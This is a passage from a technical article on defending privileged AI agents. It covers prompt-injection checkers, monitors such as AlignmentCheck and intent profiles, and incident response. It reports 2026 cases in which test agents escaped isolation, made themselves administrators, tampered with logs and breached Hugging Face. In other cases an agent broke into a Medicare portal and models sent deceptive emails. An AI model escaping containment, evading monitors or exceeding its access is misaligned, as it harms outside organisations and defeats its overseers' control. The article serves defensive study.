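Shavit also used GPT-5.2 to review flagged and blocked calls. The reviewer receives the request, the graph, the agent's earlier calls, the stopped call and the checker's reason for stopping it. It can also run short expressions, for example to test whether an email address appears in the request. It doesn't receive tool outputs, which keeps most planted text away from it. If the reviewer fails or gives an unreadable answer, the call stays stopped.

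In the version Shavit prefers, the reviewer released 7 of the 28 normal calls that had been stopped and none of the 226 harmful ones. The share of normal tasks with a stopped call fell from 27.6% to 21.1%, and attack success stayed at 5.3%. These figures come from a single set of graphs, so they differ slightly from the table. Each review took about 3.6 seconds.

The reviewer helps, but about a fifth of normal tasks still run into a refusal. It is also not fully isolated from attackers, because the agent may copy an attacker's words into the arguments of a call. Shavit tells the reviewer to treat arguments as untrusted data but didn't test an attack aimed at the reviewer.

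### A simpler tool filter and a live test

AgentDojo includes a much simpler defence called a tool filter, in which a model picks the relevant tools from the task description and the agent receives only those. In live runs with the same GPT-4o model, the filter reduced attack success to 6.5%. It did not measurably reduce completion of normal tasks, which was 69.7% with the filter and 67.1% without a defence.

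If every task with a stopped call counts as a failure, the preferred version completes only 48.7% of normal tasks in Shavit's replay. After a refusal, a real agent might find another way to finish its task or to reach an attacker's goal, so the replay probably overstates both how many normal tasks would fail and how much protection the checker gives. Shavit doesn't claim that the checker beats the filter. A team should probably start with a list of tools for each task and add argument tests where one wrong value could do serious damage.

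Google researchers have tested detailed declarations with live agents. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose designers include Tsai and Bagdasarian, who built Conseca. A model turns the user's request into a policy that can limit both the order of calls and their arguments. With Sapien, four recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, each completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than without a policy. This suggests that detailed checks can interfere with agents' work much less than Shavit's replay implies, although the two systems generate their rules differently.

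When Sapien refuses a call, it returns the reason to the agent, which sometimes lets the agent correct its mistake. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks with real software, Gemini 3.8 Flash resolved 84% of refusals within one retry. Recovery was less common on AgentDojo, where 17 of 54 refused calls led to one that Sapien allowed. Most refusals there blocked the change that the task itself required, so the agent had no alternative.

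Writing a policy took an average of 43 to 100 seconds per AgentDojo task, depending on the model. A company could avoid this delay for slow-query alerts by preparing the policy in advance.

### What the replay says about current agents

Shavit also tried a live test with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The planted text reached the agent in all 20 attacked runs, but the agent never followed the instructions. There were no successful attacks to stop, so Shavit didn't go on to test the checker live. The fall from 45.7% to 3.3% therefore describes how well the checker would have protected a model from 2024.

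The live test is too small to establish that GPT-5.2 is safe. The attack failed in all 20 runs, but its true success rate could still be as high as about 14%. The test also used the same published attack that appears in the old logs, and an attacker who wanted to reach the orders database could write a new one.

Tiffany and colleagues assume that an attacker already controls the agent completely, so their test doesn't depend on the model's resistance to attack. They then search for any sequence of calls that achieves the attacker's goal within the policy. On AgentDojo, Sapien's policies ruled out 93.2–95.2% of 949 attacks, depending on the model that wrote them. Simple lists of tools ruled out 82.7–86.8%.

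Lists of tools do well on AgentDojo because most of its attackers need a tool that the user's task doesn't. For Toolathlon, Tiffany and colleagues wrote 212 attacks that use the task's own tools and data. When Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the policies, Sapien ruled out 64.6% of these attacks, while lists of tools ruled out only 32.4%. These results are more relevant to privileged work than AgentDojo's, because the tool needed for a privileged job is often the dangerous one. For example, an agent that creates indexes must have a tool that changes the production database, so a list of tools can't remove that risk.

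### Behavioural detectors on the same attacks

Shavit also compared the checker with detectors that learn normal behaviour. AgentDojo's runs contain only a few calls each, so Shavit joined them into sessions of 20 to 30 office tasks for 12 simulated users, giving each user a typical mix of work. The learned detectors used how often each tool was called, the variety of arguments and the timing of calls. In some sessions, Shavit replaced one or two tasks with runs containing a prompt injection attack.

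When every detector was set to raise false alarms on 5% of normal events, the learned detectors caught 7–12% of the malicious calls and the checker caught 76%. One learned detector at the upper end of that range also used the checker's scores. The large gap is plausible because a malicious call can look ordinary for an office assistant and still have nothing to do with the current request.

The 5% rate makes the checker look better than it is. The checker gives only a few distinct scores, so no setting produces exactly 5%, and Shavit reached that rate by choosing at random among calls with the same score. At its normal setting, the same version flagged 17.3% of normal calls in the main test, or 9.7% with lookups exempt. If attackers hijack one task in 1,000, almost all of its alarms are false. The comparison shows that a declaration gives much better evidence about a call than a baseline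 does, but it doesn't show that the checker's alarms are rare enough to stop jobs automatically.

The result reversed when another person took over the session. The checker did no better than chance, while the best learned detector caught 24% of the intruder's calls, again with 5% false alarms. The intruder's requests produce their own intent graphs, which the agent's calls match. Shavit added the checker's scores to a learned detector, hoping to improve it, but they reduced its detection of takeovers by 4.7 percentage points.

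### Whose intent the declaration should express

The failure on takeovers follows from Shavit's decision to trust the user's request. Microsoft researchers make the opposite choice. Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, treat a request as something to check, because it may be mistaken, outside the agent's job or malicious. Their reference is an Intent Profile, a standing description of what an agent is for, which a model extracts from three trusted sources:

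- the organisation's policies
- the definition of the agent's role
- the developer's configuration, including the agent's instructions and tools

If the sources conflict, the organisation's policies take priority over the role, and the role over the configuration. A developer can add detail to one of these policies but can't permit anything it forbids. The finished profile covers the agent's purpose, the work it may do, the conditions for using each tool, the data it may use and what it must refuse.

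The two approaches can give different answers about the same call:

| Situation | Declaration written from the request | Standing profile of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The task is to create an index, and planted text asks for the customer table to go to an outside server | Stops the export | Stops the export |
| An intruder writes a task that asks for the same export | Allows the export | Stops the export |
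| The agent's role includes deleting old indexes, but the task is only to create one, and planted text asks for a deletion | Stops the deletion | May allow the deletion |

Copty and colleagues tested the difference with 887 synthetic interactions for 35 agents. They labelled each one legitimate, out of scope, a deliberate misuse of the agent for another purpose, or an attack. For the database agent, an employee's request for help with a press release would be out of scope, though the employee means no harm.

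A model given only the interaction had an average F1 score of 43% across the four labels. It scored 45% when also given the organisation's policies and the agent's configuration in their original form, and 79% when given an Intent Profile extracted from those documents instead. The score for out-of-scope requests, most of which the model had mistaken for legitimate ones, rose from 8% to 76%.

This is fairly strong evidence that a clear statement of purpose helps a model judge whether a request belongs to an agent's job. However, models wrote both the requests and the company policies, and real policies are usually longer and less consistent. The model that extracted the profiles also helped filter the test cases, which may have favoured those profiles. A manual review of 100 cases found 98 correctly labelled.

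Copty and colleagues also compared the profile with AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta that uses the user's request as its reference. AlignmentCheck has a model read an agent's reasoning and actions for signs that its goal has changed (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025, *LlamaFirewall*). In the paper's example, a travel agent reads a review page with a hidden instruction to send the user's chat history to an attacker. AlignmentCheck is meant to stop the agent when it turns from planning the trip to summarising the chat. Meta uses LlamaFirewall, the package that contains AlignmentCheck, in its own products, but the paper still describes AlignmentCheck as experimental.

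The comparison used 10,536 AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o, separate from the 887 interactions. Attacks succeeded in 2,480 of those runs. Each monitor reviewed and scored a run after it had finished.

| Monitor | AUROC | Successful attacks caught | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of the run only | 0.843 | 70.1% | 65.3% |
| Run and the agent's original configuration | 0.897 | 91.4% | 68.4% |
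| AlignmentCheck | 0.909 | 91.2% | 95.9% |
| Run and the Intent Profile | 0.949 | 93.3% | 75.9% |

The profile has the best AUROC, so it ranks successful attacks above other runs most reliably. AlignmentCheck is clearly better at the fixed threshold of 0.5 used in the last two columns. The published figures imply that AlignmentCheck raised false alarms on about 1% of the runs without a successful attack, compared with 9% for the profile. A higher threshold would reduce the profile's false alarms, but a company would need labelled runs of its own agent to choose one. Almost all the runs without a successful attack were failed attacks, and only 97 were normal runs, so neither rate is a good guide to false alarms in ordinary work.

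AgentDojo can't show whether to trust the user, because its users are always honest. A company can use both the profile, to limit what an agent may ever do, and a declaration, to limit the current task, just as a role ceiling limits a task scope. For an unattended agent, the "user" is often an alert, so the declaration, like the task scope, should not depend on a customer's words. Shavit also suggests tying intent to a standing role so that takeovers become visible, but hasn't tested this.

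The profile needs different enforcement from the declaration. Ordinary code can check a table name or count new indexes, but a model has to judge whether a call serves the agent's purpose, and planted text could mislead that model. The model should therefore be able to refuse calls that the code allows, but not to override the code's refusals. Sapien applies the same rule when a policy uses a model to compare two pieces of text.

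### Misuse that stays inside the declaration

An agent can follow its declaration exactly and still do harm. The index declaration allows one new index on the orders table but doesn't specify its columns. A steered agent could index useless columns, which would use up its only permitted change and leave the query slow. In Shavit's graphs, 61% of steps left their arguments open, usually because the request didn't determine them. Across the attacked runs, the full checker allowed 10.6% of the malicious calls it examined.

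Better declarations can close some of these gaps by linking a call to something the agent found earlier. In the case of the broken index, a policy written in Sapien's language might be:

```text
list_indexes(table="orders")@found
  . drop_index(name=PREDICATE(is_unusable))
  . create_index(table="orders")
```

The dots mean "then", and "@found" saves the database's reply. A short function, "is_unusable", checks that the named index appears in the reply and that the database has marked it as unusable. The agent can choose which unusable index to drop but can't drop a working one.

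Harmful content in a call is much harder to rule out. It accounted for 82% of the attacks that remained possible under Sapien on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon. In one Toolathlon example, the task is to compile interview feedback in a file, and the attacker wants a rejected candidate to appear as a strong hire. The agent uses the right tool and writes to the right file, so a check written in code would not catch the attack. A model could compare the summary with the original feedback, but Tiffany and colleagues count that check as defeated whenever the model reads text that an attacker may control.

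A vague task causes similar trouble, since almost any email is consistent with an instruction to "handle my inbox". A tool that runs arbitrary code is also hard to limit, because a short program can do almost anything and the checker would have to work out its effects in advance. Tiffany and colleagues turned off one such tool for all the agents in their Toolathlon tests. The gateway's fixed template avoids the problem of arbitrary code for the orders database.

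When a task has a measurable result, the declaration can also state the expected result. The index declaration could require that, within ten minutes of the build, the slow query takes less than half its previous time. If it doesn't, the gateway can remove the new index and report the job as failed. This wouldn't prevent a bad choice of columns, but the company would find out the same night, even though every request had passed its checks.

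## Stopping an agent mid-task and reconstructing what it did

The joined logs for the index job included one database entry with no match in the gateway's log. At 3:03:05 someone read the customers table through the task's account. Suppose a program that compares the two logs raises an alert five seconds later. The index build, which began at 3:02:41, then has about a minute left. Nobody is on shift, so the first response has to be automatic.

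### From the alert to a list of changes

The gateway should first refuse every new request for the task, which takes effect at once. The platform should then freeze the agent's runtime rather than shut it down, because its memory and files may hold text or commands that were never logged.

Next, the broker revokes the task's grant and every token that came from it, including the sub-agents' tokens. That would normally cut the agent off, but the unmatched entry may mean someone can use the account without going through the gateway. The broker therefore also has to block new logins in the database itself and close the account's open sessions.

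One of those sessions is building the index. A PostgreSQL session runs one statement at a time, so this one can't read customer data until the build ends. The broker could let the build finish and then immediately close the session. If the team can't guarantee that timing, cancelling the build is safer.

The gateway discards any request it has accepted but not yet sent, and records it as refused. For requests already sent, an investigator can search the gateway's log for those with no recorded effect and check each one against the database.

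The investigator also has to look for changes that never passed through the gateway, such as new accounts or scheduled jobs, since an intruder could use them to return. For the read of the customers table, the database log records the statement but usually not the rows it returned. The company should therefore assume that whoever sent the statement has every row it could have returned.

### Effects that outlast the credential

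Revoking an agent's credential prevents further requests but doesn't reverse earlier ones. PostgreSQL undoes most statements that fail partway, but not a concurrent index build. When it builds an index on a shop's orders table this way, it splits the work into several transactions so that customers can keep placing orders. An early transaction adds the index to the catalogue, marked as invalid, and later ones fill it. Cancelling the build during the later ones leaves the invalid index in place. Queries don't use it, but the database may still have to update it whenever an order changes, which can slow the shop slightly.

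The gateway could drop the invalid index under a narrow rule like the one described earlier for unusable indexes. It would first have to confirm that no build is running, because PostgreSQL also marks an index as invalid while building it.

The problem is worse when the company doesn't know whether a request took effect, for example because the gateway lost its connection to the database during the build and never got a reply. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) lists eight ways in which an agent's effects on outside systems can be inconsistent with the outcome of its job. Three of them come from acting on an unknown outcome. The table illustrates each reaction to an unknown outcome with the paper's invoice example and the index job.

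| Reaction to a missing reply | Paying an invoice | Building an index |
|---|---|---|
| Send the request again | The company may pay twice | The database may build the same index twice |
| Assume that it worked | The invoice may stay unpaid | The broker may close the task while queries are still slow |
| Undo it anyway | A refund may go through for a payment that never happened | The gateway may drop an index that somebody else built |

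The index job is fairly well protected. The gateway's template names the index after the task, so PostgreSQL rejects a second request to create it while the first index exists. The gateway can also check in the catalogue whether the index exists and is valid.

Many outside services offer no such lookup. Trofimov and Novikov argue that without an authoritative answer from the service, no procedure can both finish the job and guarantee a correct result. Waiting avoids a wrong guess but leaves the job unfinished. They leave formal proofs for later work, though the argument follows a long-known limit on delivering a message exactly once over an unreliable connection.

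Stopping a job partway through its steps can also leave things in a bad state. In the paper's example, an agent with a budget of €1,500 books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, which puts the trip over budget, so the agent cancels it and gets back the hotel money but not the fare. A similar problem can arise when an agent replaces an old database index with a better one. If it drops the old index first and an alert stops it before it builds the new one, the table has neither. Building the new index first leaves the shop with a working index wherever the job stops.

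Some effects can't be reversed because other people have already reacted to them. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of a supplier who acts on an offer that the agent later withdraws. If the customer table has left the company, deleting the copy on the outside server doesn't undo the disclosure to anyone who has already read it.

Ideally, each tool's description would explain how to check a call and how to undo it. Trofimov and Novikov examined the descriptions of 98,291 tools on public MCP servers. MCP lets a server mark a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat or open to the outside world, but it has no field for undoing a call or looking up its outcome. The marks are also optional. One publisher supplied 45% of the tools, and 47.2% of the rest had no marks at all. The researchers never called the tools, so some may behave better than their descriptions suggest. A company still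 has to work out the checks and remedies for each tool itself, and should do so before giving an agent access to it.

### Automatic stops, read-only access and people

A company can respond to an alert by stopping the job automatically, limiting the agent to read access, or handing the decision to a person.

An automatic stop is the fastest option, but false alarms can interrupt legitimate work, and even a justified stop can leave work half done, as with the index. An automatic stop suits the alert at 3:03 because the evidence is strong and customer data is at risk.

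Restricting the agent to read-only access is a milder response that lets it finish its diagnosis. This would work well if the agent had asked for an unexpected second index, since the likely harm is a bad change, but poorly for the alert at 3:03, where the suspected harm is itself a read. It also depends on the company still being able to enforce the limit, which is doubtful if someone has bypassed the gateway.

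A person can weigh facts that the rules don't cover, but takes time and may decide wrongly. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI set a time limit on this decision for its own tests. Severe alerts page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically when nobody responds.

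Pausing by default is sensible, but 30 minutes is too long to leave a privileged agent running. At ten requests a second, it could send 18,000 requests in that time. For a job like the index build, the company should pause the agent at once and use the 30 minutes to decide whether to resume it. A pause does little harm here, because the database can finish building the index without the agent.

### The attack on Hugging Face

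In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. They had no direct internet access and shared a credential for an internal service that supplied software packages. OpenAI's technical report says they broke out of this environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

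| Date in 2026 | What the agents did or obtained | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package service | Around this time, an OpenAI team noticed disallowed internet access and agents leaving each other messages |
| 26–27 June | Became administrators of the package service | Responders traced an alert to the test and advised that it need not stop |
| 5 July | Had overloaded the package service, which failed late on 4 July | OpenAI took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
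| 8 July | Reached the internet again, a day after tests resumed | OpenAI had not yet noticed |
| 11–13 July | Took Hugging Face production credentials, ran code on 41 of its servers' worker processes and copied four private code repositories | Hugging Face detected the intrusion that week |
| 19–20 July | Became administrators at OpenAI again | OpenAI investigated an alert and linked its agents to the attack |

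OpenAI made that link nine days after its agents first took data from Hugging Face's production systems, and 23 days after the June alert. It says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI reached this conclusion in hindsight, when it knew what to look for. The June alert reached people who let the test continue, so an earlier page would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

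Hugging Face noticed its break-in sooner. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a language model sorted the company's security alerts and that several weak signals together exposed the break-in. The company revoked the affected credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines. It then had AI agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of the days such work usually takes.

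Commercial models unexpectedly refused to analyze the log because it was full of real attack commands, so Hugging Face switched to an open model on its own machines. That also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Any company that plans to use a model to investigate incidents should test it on similar material beforehand.

skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes a later timeline from Hugging Face that covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. It includes only the actions investigators could recover, so the true number may be higher. The recovered actions were detailed enough to reconstruct the attack, but Hugging Face didn't know which model was responsible when it first reported the attack. Matching records at Hugging Face and OpenAI linked the attack to OpenAI's agents. Among its agents' files, OpenAI found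 credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced, and both companies' investigations had found the same outside account and the address of OpenAI's package service.

OpenAI also had its models' written reasoning, which helped establish why the agents acted as they did. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how three outside investigators examined the agents' behaviour during six days at OpenAI. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the shared message board between 7 and 13 July, and that OpenAI chose those dates. The agents also tried to tamper with logs, but OpenAI says that none of the attempts it found changed the logs its monitors read.

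### Which controls would have mattered

A narrower starting grant would probably not have stopped the agents. They began with a low-risk credential and exploited a flaw to get an administrator's credential from the package service. A broker can only refuse requests that go through it. OpenAI removed the shared credential on 5 and 6 July and blocked the paths the agents had used, but the agents found another flaw within two days.

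Separate credentials for each agent would have made it easier to trace each agent's actions and to cut off one agent at a time. Routinely comparing the accounts on the package service with those OpenAI had authorised might have helped more. Agents created two administrator accounts on 26 June, but responders did not find evidence of an unauthorised account until 5 July, after the service had failed. By 20 July, responders had 22 administrator accounts to remove.

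The cleanup also shows why an investigation has to cover everything an agent leaves behind. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package service's storage, and used it to make themselves administrators again. Revoking every known credential would not have prevented this, because the key let the agents create new ones. OpenAI had to replace the key and rebuild the systems around it.

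Once the agents were inside Hugging Face, OpenAI's PAM could not control their access. They used credentials that Hugging Face's users had exposed on the internet, then credentials from Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI's broker would not have issued those credentials and could not have revoked them. OpenAI could stop the agents or block their network access, but only Hugging Face could invalidate the credentials. An agent found 14 working user tokens with write access in a single public dataset. Those tokens would have been much less useful to it if Hugging Face had made them expire quickly or work only with a secret key.

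A limit on how long an agent may struggle with a task could also have reduced the risk. According to OpenAI, the test's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has solved, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could work longer were more likely to join the discussion. An agent that can't finish an ordinary job may be stuck for a harmless reason, but it should lose its extra permissions while someone investigates.

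### The Medicare statistics portal

On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI told the government that the agent had made the server carry out instructions "without a private account or password". The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file.

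Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament. During a review of past agent runs, OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. It waited 29 more days before emailing Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline on 15 September, 88 days after the break-in.

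The agency evidently had not noticed the intrusion. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that it might have gone undiscovered without the email. Most of what investigators know about the agent's actions therefore comes from OpenAI's records. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records or personal information, and a government briefing on 18 September reached the same conclusion while the agency was still checking its own logs. This conclusion is reassuring, but it depends on how completely the two sets of logs captured what the agent did.

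No credential broker at either organisation could have prevented this, because the agent didn't use a credential. The portal needed fixing, and OpenAI needed a control on what its agents could send to outside websites. A list of permitted sites might not have been enough, since a statistics portal is a reasonable place to research medical spending. A tool that could only fetch published pages and reports would have been safer. Requests that didn't fit the declared task should also have raised an alert when the agent made them.

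Finding such incidents afterwards is expensive. OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for others, and it has notified more than 100 organisations. It now monitors models in real time during training as well. Kwon told the hearing that this had allowed OpenAI to warn the government of New South Wales about a later incident within 48 hours (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). The Medicare warning took 83 days. Finding incidents sooner can account for most of the improvement in warning times, but a company also needs to decide in advance whom to contact and how much it must know first.

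### Traces on other people's systems

An agent can leave things on outside services that its operator cannot remove. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 actions in which models under test tried to compromise real people and organisations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the models created fake identities on GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The institute had to work with GitHub to remove what the models had left and notify the users they had contacted, which revoking the models' credentials would not have done.

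The outside service may also hold the best record. OpenAI agents wrote roughly 17,000 posts on a German software wiki, which OpenAI didn't disclose publicly at the time. Outside researchers reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published an account in September (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). Investigators should ask the owners of affected services to preserve their logs before cleanup begins.

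### When an agent deletes a production database

PAM has far more influence when an agent does damage with its own company's credentials. Bindschaedler and colleagues use the scenario of a coding agent that deletes a production database. Investigators then need to establish which call the agent made, which policy check the call passed and whether a person approved it. If the agent had a developer's full rights over a shop's orders database, deleting it would break the shop almost immediately. People would notice within minutes, but stopping the agent then would be too late to prevent the deletion.

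Nearly every control described earlier applies here. Either a task scope without the right to drop tables or a gateway with fixed templates would have prevented the deletion, and investigators could answer their questions directly from the request record.

The backups need a separate account that no agent can use, or the same credential could delete them too. Even with good backups, restoring the database loses any changes made since the last one. If the last backup ran at midnight and the agent deleted the database at 3 a.m., the company loses three hours of orders. Customers have already paid for those orders, so the company has to rebuild them from the payment provider's records.
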